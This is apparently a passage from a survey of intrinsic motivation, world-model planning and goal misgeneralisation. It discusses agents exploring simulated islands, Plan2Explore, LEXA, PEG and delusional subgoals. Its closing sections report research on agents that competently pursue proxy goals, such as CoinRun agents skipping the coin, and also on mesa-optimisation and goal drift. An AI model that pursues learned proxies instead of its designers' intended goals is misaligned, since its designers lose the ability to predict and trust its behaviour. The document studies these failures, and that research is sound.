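In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a much stronger model and no separate step for generating goals. They placed thirteen copies of an agent called Eko, built from the coding assistant Claude Code and the model Claude Opus 4.7, on identical simulated islands. Each island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The tallest point was called the Spire. Eko received text descriptions and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects.

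Each agent ran for thirty hours without an assigned task. Every hour, the researchers cleared its working context and reset the island but kept its files. One file was a log of past events, which the agent could add to but was told never to rewrite. Another held knowledge and techniques, which the agent was meant to correct as it learned.

The agents built towers and staircases, climbed, and laid out cubes as letters, mandalas and constellations. They used the ring as a basketball hoop and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, and four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Some rested, answering several prompts in a row with only a full stop each time.

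Several agents used their notes to choose what to do. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. It began by checking the list of figures it had already made, then picked a new one, such as a butterfly, an hourglass or a sailboat. Agent 10 started its 22nd hour with a note that it had not yet managed to juggle two blocks, and set out to do so.

The agent's first success, a record of ten perfect cycles, was false. When it tried fifty, it saw that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to rise and fall. Its program had been catching the blocks just after releasing them. The agent changed the timing, completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds and corrected its notes.

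In its sixth hour, Agent 1 noticed that a block thrown during a jump went about six units higher than the agent had predicted. It suspected that the block inherited the speed of the agent's body, so a throw made while falling should peak lower than one made while standing. The falling throw peaked at 16.27 and the standing throw at 19.55. The agent wrote down the rule and later used it to plan throws from a raised platform. Six of the thirteen agents discovered this effect, which the researchers did not know their simulator contained.

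### Testing what the notes were worth

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful, Cloos and colleagues gave each one four tasks, with one hour for each task in a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with thirteen otherwise identical agents whose memory files contained only the original instructions.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents without notes |
|---|---|---|
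| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall, and every agent built higher than 4 |

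The notes made the biggest difference when a task depended on a technique that was hard to find in an hour. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. The researchers had built this effect into the island to see whether agents would find it, so the tower task suited what agents could discover there. One agent without notes discovered the effect by accident during the test and built five towers.

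Cloos and colleagues then deleted specific knowledge from the files of three agents and ran each agent five times on every task, both with and without the deletions. Without its notes on the rock, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, but its scores on the other tasks did not change. Without its notes on throwing during a jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it put more objects on the Spire when that was the task, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

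Agent 7's notes contained the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers removed this belief, its towers became significantly taller.

These deletions are the best evidence that the notes affected performance, because nothing else about the agents changed. But the researchers selected the three agents and the entries to delete, and the five repetitions all used the same agent's history, so the results do not show how often notes in general help or harm performance.

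### When a note rules out a goal

A false note can do more damage when it concerns what is possible. Agent 12 tried jumping, saw its height change by about 0.02 units and recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing. It later added that "Climbing is a dead end" and that it should not waste time on the platforms. The other twelve agents all recorded that jumping while moving gets them onto higher platforms. Agent 12 never got onto one during its thirty hours on the island or in the tests afterwards.

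The instructions in the memory file told agents to distinguish what they had verified from what they only suspected. This did not help agent 12, which treated one poor measurement as verification. It read its own advice at the start of each new session, and that advice discouraged the attempts that could have shown it was wrong. Agent 9 made a similar mistake when it recorded that the rock could not be placed, but in its second hour it tried again from a greater height, succeeded and used the rock to climb the Spire.

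Many of the goal selectors in the previous section make some choices at random, which keeps goals from disappearing, but Eko's notes had no equivalent. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share what they have found, since different agents made different mistakes. They did not delete agent 12's entry to see whether the agent would climb, so the evidence that the entry kept it on the ground is the close match between the entry's advice and the agent's behaviour.

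### How much of the behaviour was self-directed

No one told the agents to bowl or draw butterflies, but they had plenty of other guidance. Each agent had a file called SOUL.md that contained the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic request to keep going and do whatever it wanted.

Cloos and colleagues tested the effect of the personality file by running five more agents without it and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the agents did not need to be told that they were curious in order to pursue a similar range. However, with only five runs and a fixed list of activity types, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. These agents also kept the original memory files, which contained instructions to record events and techniques, and the rest of the set-up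 was unchanged.

The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 did far less, even though they received the full instructions, including the personality file. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the model may not be the only cause.

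Much of what the Claude agents chose to do probably came from their training. Basketball, constellations and Christmas trees come from human culture, just as the leap-year checker in Nachkov and colleagues' experiment comes from programming exercises. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples cannot explain everything, because the agents learned facts about a new world and used them later. The deletion tests support this argument for the agents' techniques, but provide less evidence about why an agent chose to build a tower or throw a block.

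The experiment's design also kept the agents active. In earlier trials, agents became less active after a few hours in a single session and often fell into idle loops. Hourly resets helped to prevent this. They also cleared away whatever an agent had built, which gave it a reason to start something else. No person or reward function picked Eko's activities, but Cloos and colleagues did not test how long it would have kept choosing its own without the resets and the messages telling it to continue.

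## What intrinsic motivation contributes to planning

An agent plans when it uses a world model to predict the results of actions before taking them. Intrinsic motivation can help through a curiosity reward, a goal selector, or both. A curiosity reward can lead the agent to collect experience that makes its world model more accurate, and a goal selector can divide a long task into subgoals that the agent can reach.

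Some agents search through possible futures just before each action. Most agents in this section instead use their world model to simulate many practice runs, called imagined rollouts, and train a policy on them, so the planning happens before the agent has to act.

### Exploring before there is a task

An ordinary curious agent gets its reward only after it has reached a new situation, when the situation is already a little less new. It can't calculate a prediction error for an imagined situation, because there is no actual result to compare with the prediction. An agent with several models can calculate how much they disagree about an imagined situation, because this depends only on their predictions.

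Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used disagreement in this way to build Plan2Explore, an agent that controls simulated robots from small images. It starts with a few random episodes and then repeats four steps:

1. It trains a world model on everything it has seen. The model compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how the list will change after each action.
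2. It trains five smaller models to predict the features of the next image.
3. It imagines rollouts that start from remembered situations. The reward at each imagined step is the variance of the five predictions, and the agent adjusts its exploration policy to increase the total.
4. It follows this policy in the real environment and adds the results to its memory.

Later the designer supplies a reward function for a task. The agent uses it to label its stored experience, learns to predict the reward, and trains a new policy in imagination, all without needing to act in the environment again.

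Looking several steps ahead matters when the agent has to pass through familiar places to reach an unfamiliar one. Suppose one path has a disagreement of 0.1 at the first step and none afterwards, while another crosses two familiar squares and then reaches a door where the disagreement is 0.4. With γ at 0.9, the first path is worth 0.1 and the second 0.9² × 0.4, or about 0.32. An agent that looks only one step ahead chooses the first. Sekar and colleagues tested an agent with roughly this limitation on eight tasks. After exploration and brief practice on each task, it averaged 259 points out of 1,000, compared with 644 for Plan2Explore.

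They also measured how well each agent did on 20 tasks after 3.5 million steps of exploration, with no practice. The table includes an agent that collected its data with random actions and one that received the task reward throughout.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah, running | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
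| Hopper, hopping | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger, turning an object (hard version) | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |

Plan2Explore's average score is 81% of the task-trained agent's, compared with 49% for random actions. Curiosity helped the cheetah a great deal, since it can't learn about running from random movements. None of the exploring agents learned to walk well on four legs. Each experiment had three runs, so the smaller differences on single tasks may be due to chance.

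In another test, Sekar and colleagues took the world model of a cheetah agent trained to run forwards and used it to train policies for running backwards and for flipping. The agent's experience was of running forwards, so the results were about as poor as with random data. Plan2Explore did well on all four cheetah tasks. If the designer already knows the task, however, training on that task usually works better. Agents trained on a known task for 1.15 million steps each averaged 700 points over the eight tasks, while Plan2Explore averaged the 644 mentioned above after a million steps of exploration and 150,000 of practice.

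### Twenty-four rewards in the same planner

Keller and colleagues extended this method to compare 24 intrinsic rewards. All the agents used DreamerV3, a later version of the system Plan2Explore is based on, and the researchers let the intrinsic reward affect the world model only through the experience the agent collected. Agents explored for a million steps in each of 25 control tasks, with joint sensor readings as input, and for five million steps in *Craftax*, with images as input.

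A world model also needs a way of choosing what to keep when it compresses an observation into a list of numbers. Keller and colleagues compared three methods. The first trains the model to reconstruct the observation from its compressed version. The second trains it to predict the compressed version of the next observation. The third trains it to match the compressed version of the current observation and to avoid repeating the same information in different numbers.

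They ranked the families of rewards by scoring each reward from 0 (worst of the 24) to 100 (best) in six settings and averaging the scores for the four best members of each family.

| Family | Average rank score | Best way of representing observations |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 83 | Reconstruction |
| Visiting rare states | 65 | Reconstruction |
| Competence, such as empowerment | 53 | Predicting the next compressed observation |

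Picking the best four members of each family somewhat favours curiosity, which had nine to choose from. The family for rare states had only four, so its weakest member counted too. Keller and colleagues also picked the best four using the same results that they then averaged. Four of the six settings used the same two-legged walking robot. The ranking also depends on the purpose, since a competence reward did best when Kutscher and colleagues compared agents with real fruit flies.

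In *Craftax*, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained score, whereas many agents matched the task-trained score on the control tasks. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the game, in which a player has to gather materials and craft tools in the right order. Learning from images doesn't explain the gap on its own, because agents that saw the walking robot through a camera still did well. In a simulated kitchen, the agent trained with random network distillation learned to operate the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards led to an agent that could open the hinged cabinet.

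### Practice after exploration

The researchers then replaced each agent's policy with an untrained one, kept its world model and stored experience, and let it practise. Any advantage therefore had to come from what the agent had learned about its environment while exploring. After 500,000 steps of practice in *Craftax*, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up, which rewards novelty both within an episode and over the agent's lifetime, scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

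That is a sixfold reduction in practice on the task, but it leaves out the five million steps of exploration. Counting those, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent could reach in 3.1 million. For one known task, exploring first took more steps than it saved. It could be worthwhile if the agent reuses the same world model for several tasks, or if mistakes during practice do much more harm than mistakes during exploration.

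Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because its record of recent states makes up for the world model's weak memory. This is harder to believe because the version they tested compared each imagined state only with earlier states in the same 15-step rollout, and crafting a stone pickaxe takes much longer than 15 steps. The lifetime part of the reward may matter more, although random network distillation, which supplies that part, did slightly worse on its own. Averaged over nine settings, practice after exploration with random network distillation raised the score by 20.1% of a task-trained agent's score, relative to starting from nothing, compared with 23.8% for Never Give Up.

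More elaborate rewards were often no better than simple ones. On the same measure, plain prediction error gained 17.7% and the version with action-related features gained 12.8%. A simple disagreement reward gained 19.8%, compared with 18.0% and 10.7% for two more sophisticated ways of estimating information gain. Proto-RL, which rewards visiting rare states, gained 25.8%, more than any of these, although its family ranked below curiosity. The family ranking is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing a single reward.

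### When more imagined practice hurts

Imagined practice doesn't require interaction with the real environment, so an agent can do a lot of it. Keller and colleagues gave the agent 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 policy updates in imagination before letting it practise in the real environment. With the walking robot, more imagined practice improved both the agent's first attempts and its later learning.

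In *Craftax*, raising the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the first attempts but slowed later learning. At 500,000, the first attempts were no better and later learning was much worse. Keller and colleagues think the world model predicted familiar situations accurately but predicted the steps needed for further progress poorly. A policy that trains for a long time in such a model becomes very good at the familiar part and is then less likely to try anything else.

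This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates trained from scratch in a finished world model, while those with 500,000 had trained alongside the model throughout exploration, when it was still changing. The comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 avoids this difference, and it shows the same harm on a smaller scale.

### Choosing goals with a world model

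The agents described so far maximised a reward and had no explicit goals. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA, an agent whose goals are images. It has two policies that share a world model. The explorer works like Plan2Explore and looks for images the agent hasn't seen. The achiever picks images at random from memory and learns, mostly in imagination, to reach the situations they show. After training, a user gives the achiever an image of a desired result, and the achiever tries to bring that result about.

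The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the picture. The agent can use the similarity between the compressed images, or it can learn from its own rollouts to estimate how many steps separate them. The table gives success rates on 40 test pictures.

| Environment | LEXA, image similarity | LEXA, number of steps | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 6% | 38% | Under 1% |
| Two blocks and two bins | 46% | 69% | 35% |
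| Poses of a four-legged robot | 56% | 31% | 23% |
| Poses of a two-legged robot | 73% | 37% | 40% |

Similarity to the goal picture works for poses, where the robot controls almost everything in the picture. In the kitchen, the robot can match most of the picture just by putting its arm in the right place, so it neglects the kettle. The other measure gives it little credit for moving its arm, because that takes few steps.

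The experiment also separates exploration from learning to reach goals. Mendonca and colleagues gave LEXA's explorer to two earlier methods, one of them DIAYN. Even with good data, neither exceeded 16% in any environment. When they removed the explorer from LEXA, the agent never discovered the more interesting tasks, so the achiever could not practise them.

LEXA practises goals drawn at random, whereas Planning Exploratory Goals (PEG) uses the world model to choose them. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents the method. In the first half of each training episode, the agent heads for a goal. In the second half, it explores from wherever it has ended up, following a policy trained on disagreement. As in Go-Explore, the goal is a stopping point on the way to unfamiliar territory.

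An obvious choice is the least familiar place in memory. But a half-trained agent may fail to get there, and the place may be a dead end from which there is nothing left to explore. PEG instead looks for the goal g that maximises

average of V(s_T), where s_T is the state in which the attempt ends

V is the total disagreement reward that the agent expects to collect by exploring from the state where its attempt at a goal ends. To estimate the average V for each candidate goal, PEG simulates the current policy's attempt to reach it. If trying for a goal at the end of a blind alley leaves the agent in a state worth 1, and trying for a goal behind a wall leaves it at a junction worth 5, PEG chooses the goal behind the wall, whether or not the agent would reach it.

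Halfway through training in a maze, a simulated four-legged ant using PEG had made about 68,000 visits to states in the most distant area, compared with about 3,000 for a method that always chose the rarest remembered states as goals. A robot arm trained with PEG stacked three blocks in about 30% of attempts, while every other method stayed close to zero. Early in the ant's training, PEG set some goals inside a solid wall, but it stopped doing so as the policy and world model improved. The agent did worse when Hu and colleagues restricted the choice of goals to states already in memory.

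Both systems choose goals to improve training. At test time the achiever receives only a picture of the final state, even when it has to move a kettle, a switch and a cabinet door in turn. To break such a task into steps, the agent would have to plan a sequence of subgoals.

### Subgoals that don't exist

An agent can plan with subgoals by treating them as places on a map. A generative model proposes some states, the agent estimates how hard it is to get from one to another, and the planner looks for the best route to the final goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Skipper. Each step of the plan may stand for many actions, so a long task becomes a short sequence. Skipper's proposals come from a model of past experience and don't require a curiosity reward.

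However, a generative model can propose states that don't exist or that the agent can't reach. Zhao studied this in a grid world where the agent has to pick up a sword and a shield, avoid lava and then defeat a monster. Some proposed states are impossible, such as one with the agent missing from the grid. Others are possible but out of reach. For example, the agent can't put the sword down once it has it, so it can no longer reach a state in which it has only the shield. In the six-by-six maze, a square in column 9 would be impossible, and a fork the agent has already passed would be out of reach.

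Such proposals are a particular problem for planners. A planner that takes no account of feasibility values a target as

reward on the way + γᴰ × V(target)

where D is the estimated number of steps and V(target) is the reward it expects to collect afterwards. The real value depends on where the agent actually ends up, so it should use V of that state instead. Suppose the genuine route takes 20 steps to a state beside the monster with both items, and the model also proposes an impossible state, equally valuable, that seems to be 4 steps away. With γ at 0.9, no reward on the way and V at 1, the genuine target is worth 0.12 and the impossible one 0.66. The planner chooses the impossible one. If the agent then walks into the lava, the real value was zero.

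This is worse than an ordinary error because the planner compares many targets and picks the one with the highest estimate. Underestimating a target does little harm when there are other good ones, but overestimating one can determine the whole plan. Zhao calls the result delusional planning. In a chain of subgoals, one impossible link can make the whole route look short.

PEG avoids part of this problem because it scores a goal by the state in which the attempt is predicted to end. An impossible goal does no harm as long as the world model correctly predicts what the agent will do when given that goal. However, the model must predict the whole attempt, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on simulated attempts may be a weakness in long tasks.

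### Rejecting impossible targets

Zhao's remedy leaves the planner and the generative model as they are and adds an evaluator that checks each proposal. The evaluator learns how many steps the agent would need to get from a state s to a target g, using the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. If s′ meets the target, D(s′, g) is 0. If the attempt ends anywhere else, it is infinite.

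If the agent can reach a target, the zero at that target stops the estimates from growing indefinitely. They settle at 1 for the square beside it, 2 for the square before that, and so on. An impossible target has no such zero. If the estimates start at 3 on every square, one round of updates raises them all to 4, the next raises them to 5, and they keep growing until the planner has no reason to choose that target, even though nobody has labelled it impossible.

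In practice the evaluator gives a probability for each number of steps up to a limit. A planner that allows five steps per subgoal adds up the first five probabilities and rejects the target if the total is close to zero. A planner that allows only one step per subgoal can use the same evaluator.

Choosing the training data is harder, because hindsight relabelling, the usual source, uses only targets that the agent has reached. An evaluator trained on these alone has no examples of impossible targets and may misjudge them as badly as the planner did. Zhao therefore adds two kinds of examples: targets that the generative model proposes, including its mistakes, and states from other episodes of the same task, which train the evaluator to recognise real states that the agent can't reach from its current state. Wrongly rejecting a safe subgoal also matters, because the planner may then choose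 a riskier one.

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) report in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* that the evaluator significantly reduced delusional behaviour and improved performance in several kinds of planning agents. Their experiments were controlled, and the sword-and-shield world is simple enough to calculate exactly which targets are reachable, so it is possible to tell delusional plans from unlucky ones. However, it is a much easier setting than a kitchen seen through a camera. Zhao wrote a version for Dreamer, in which the agent ignores imagined states that the evaluator rejects, but didn't have enough computing power to produce results. Plan2Explore, LEXA and PEG all use versions of Dreamer, so we don't yet know how much the evaluator would help them.

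### Language-model agents and real tasks

All these experiments took place in games and simulators. Mendonca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers still had to demonstrate the benefits on real systems, and Keller and colleagues also leave tests on real robots to future work.

These gains may not carry over directly to language-model agents working on long real tasks. A Dreamer agent starts with an untrained world model, so almost anything it finds is useful. A language model has already learned a great deal from text, and in the search experiment described earlier, training with an exploration bonus did worse than ordinary training. Exploration is also less practical on real tasks. An agent can restart *Craftax* thousands of times, but it can't take five million steps trying things out in a company's accounts.

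The simulated island experiment comes closer to a test, since what the agents learned in thirty hours without a task helped with some later tasks. But the agents had no curiosity reward or separate world model, and each later task lasted only an hour. Subgoals may be riskier for such agents than for Zhao's, because a sentence can describe an impossible state as easily as a possible one, and checking whether that state can be reached may take days of work. A convincing test would give two groups of language-model agents the same total budget on long real tasks, let one group use part of it to explore first, and report how much exploration used as well as the results.

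## Goal misgeneralisation: definition and experiments

Exploration and planning can make an agent more capable, but they don't determine what it will use its abilities for after training. The agent in the altered maze described at the start passed the exit and went to the empty corner. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined this kind of failure and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

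### Agents and devices

In words, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To make "appears to pursue" something they could calculate, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. Under one explanation, the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function R. Under the other, it is a device, which follows a fixed rule such as turning left at every wall and pursues nothing. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

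P_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R), summed over the possible reward functions

P_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d), summed over the possible devices

P(R) and P(d) are the probabilities of each reward function and device before anyone has seen the behaviour. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if

test reward is low and P_agent(τ) > P_device(τ)

on average over its trajectories in the new environment. The same quantities show which goal fits best, because P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) × P(R).

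The agent in the altered maze gets no reward for going to the empty corner. Suppose its goal is equally likely to be any of the 36 squares, and that an agent pursuing a square never makes a mistake. Under the agent explanation, the walk to the corner then has a probability of at least 1/36. If the only device considered is one that tosses a coin at each of the ten forks, the walk has a probability of 1/1,024 under the device explanation. The walk is at least 28 times as probable under the agent explanation, so it meets both conditions.

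Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote out four kinds of trajectory and calculated both probabilities, without training any agents. The table gives the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Type of trajectory | −log P_agent | −log P_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: shortest path to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
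| Goal misgeneralisation: same path, although the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incompetence: random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralising policy, the two numbers differ by 15.9, which with natural logarithms makes the agent explanation about eight million times more probable than the device explanation. For the incompetent policy, the device explanation is about 14 times more probable. The misgeneralising and robust policies both count as agents, and only the reward distinguishes them.

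This shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but the researchers had built each case to fit its category. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible probabilities for every possible goal, and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. In their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the agent's behaviour matched it.

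*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Suppose the agent in the maze cannot see the exit once the exit has moved. Its efficient walk to the corner still meets the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but not this stricter one, because the agent could not have headed for the exit.

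In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. In training, an expert partner visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still follows and collects penalties.

Goal misgeneralisation does not require a separate test phase. In an online discussion of the work, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, the researchers point out that everything an agent has experienced so far can count as training for its next action. Another of their agents, which never stopped learning, learned to chop down trees as fast as possible and wiped them out, although chopping more slowly would have earned more in the long run. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but it could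 not have recovered if the trees had been unable to grow back.

### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments in Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels. Unless stated otherwise, they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen image as input. Training on so many levels normally prevents an agent from memorising a sequence of moves.

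In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. It picked up the coin slightly more often than an agent that could not see it, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behaviour.

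They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of levels were changed this way, agents went for the coin far more reliably at test time, and larger shares helped further. The original agent's problem was therefore that nearly all of its training levels had the coin in the same place, even though the scenery and obstacles varied, and not that coins were too hard to find or recognise.

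A maze game gave a similar result. The researchers trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. The agent still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region near the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents succeeded more often in fully random mazes, but still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

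In the next test, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training reward did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so this is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines.

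A preference for colour over shape only partly explains why the agent chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. In some of the original mazes, the agent may have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and its training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

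The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. The agent receives separate red, green and blue versions of each image, and yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through either. If it relies on the green version, a yellow gem appears bright there and a red line does not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on a black background by checking whether agents that preferred green lines to red ones also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

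The choice of colour channel is arbitrary and can differ between agents trained with the same procedure. Of a further 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one both remained highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A designer who had tested only a few of these agents would probably have missed it.

In Keys and Chests, the last of Langosco and colleagues' games, the proxy goal never matched the reward exactly, unlike in the other games. Opening a chest earned the agent a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys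 in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

### Two proxies in one agent

The learning algorithm in these experiments trains a policy and a value function together, and uses the value function's predictions to train the policy. The researchers tested the CoinRun agent's value function on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the value function had learned a proxy too.

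Langosco and colleagues showed that the policy and the value function had learned different proxies by making the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest prediction when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. A policy that matched this value function would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the agent went through and kept moving right every time it reached the wall (n = 114). The policy's proxy was moving right and the value function's was being at the wall, while the reward function had rewarded only the coin. Langosco and colleagues describe the policy's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

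A designer may therefore be unable to predict what the agent will do from what its value function favours. A policy could also misgeneralise even if its value function had learned the right goal, although this experiment did not include such a case.

### Why agents learn proxies

Langosco and colleagues give two prerequisites for goal misgeneralisation. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, since otherwise it will simply fail in a new situation. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but not in the new situation. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so they are of little use for predicting when goal misgeneralisation will happen. If two goals fit the training data equally well, the one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and learning algorithm.

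A proxy can be easier to learn because it is simpler. The CoinRun agent can move right without recognising coins. A proxy can also provide more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. They also cite Singh and colleagues, who found that agents with limited experience can earn more of the true reward by training on a suitable substitute.

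An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training data slightly favours the intended one. If only one training level in a thousand distinguishes the two goals, an agent that fails all of those levels and is otherwise perfect still succeeds 99.9% of the time, so training may do little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses this problem formally.

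### Four failures that look similar

Goal misgeneralisation differs from incompetence. The gridworld policy that moves at random when it starts in an unfamiliar place is incompetent because it does badly by every goal, whereas the CoinRun agent does well at reaching the end of the level. The difference affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a learned estimate of reward. A better world model would make the agent less likely to blunder, but it would also make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively if its estimate of reward is biased.

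One reader in the online discussion objected that all these examples are failures of capability, because the environment suddenly changes and the agent has no chance to adapt. The objection is partly right, since an agent that had learned more about its task would not have made these mistakes. But it ignores the difference between an agent that gets stuck and one that crosses a whole level to reach the wrong place. The second agent can do more harm, because it can use its skills to bring about outcomes that an incompetent agent would reach only by accident. Shah and colleagues agreed with another reader that systems put in odd situations do not yet usually stay this competent while pursuing the wrong goal, but they expected that to change as systems became more general.

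The maze with a bonus for moving closer to the exit is an example of reward misspecification, because its reward function rewards the agent for entering dead ends. In CoinRun, the agent that skips the coin gets no reward, so its failure is one of goal misgeneralisation. We can therefore distinguish the two failures by checking what reward the behaviour would have received in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur at once, if a designer specifies the reward imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly.

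Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from reward misspecification when people supply the reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would still explain how to rob a grocery store. During training, OpenAI told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first. Shah and colleagues asked the InstructGPT researchers how the raters would have scored such an answer, and the researchers guessed that some would have scored it highly and others poorly. Shah and colleagues suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the robbery advice is goal misgeneralisation, and otherwise it is reward misspecification. The case remains undecided because nobody can rerun the training to find out.

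**Mesa-optimisation** occurs when a model learns to run its own optimisation process, for example by searching through plans for the one that best serves an internal objective. If that objective differs from the designer's, goal misgeneralisation can follow, but a policy can also misgeneralise without an internal search. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained a policy in the form of a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read. The policy solved a small grid world called DistShift, but its rules showed that it had not learned the general goal. Such a tree cannot contain a hidden search. A model can also run an internal search without goal misgeneralisation. For example, a prediction system might search for ways to make accurate predictions, as its designer wanted, and settle on making self-fulfilling ones. Langosco and colleagues say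 that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimisation.

**Goal drift** occurs when an agent starts a long task with the right goal and gradually moves away from it. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, the agent's behaviour resembles drift even though its policy does not change. The agent has to collect apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Training episodes are short, so monsters are nearly always around and shields are nearly always worth having. In a longer episode the monsters eventually disappear, but the agent goes on collecting shields. To distinguish misgeneralisation from drift, a researcher could start a fresh episode with no monsters. An agent that immediately goes for the shields has misgeneralised. If it collects apples in the fresh episode and turns to shields only after a long history, that is evidence of drift.

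### Whether "goal" explains anything

A sceptic could say that "it wants to reach the corner" only redescribes the fact that it goes to the corner. Observation alone certainly can't identify a goal completely. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* makes this precise by splitting the uncertainty that remains about a goal after someone has watched the behaviour:

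H(G | ξ) = H(G | Z) + H(Z | ξ)

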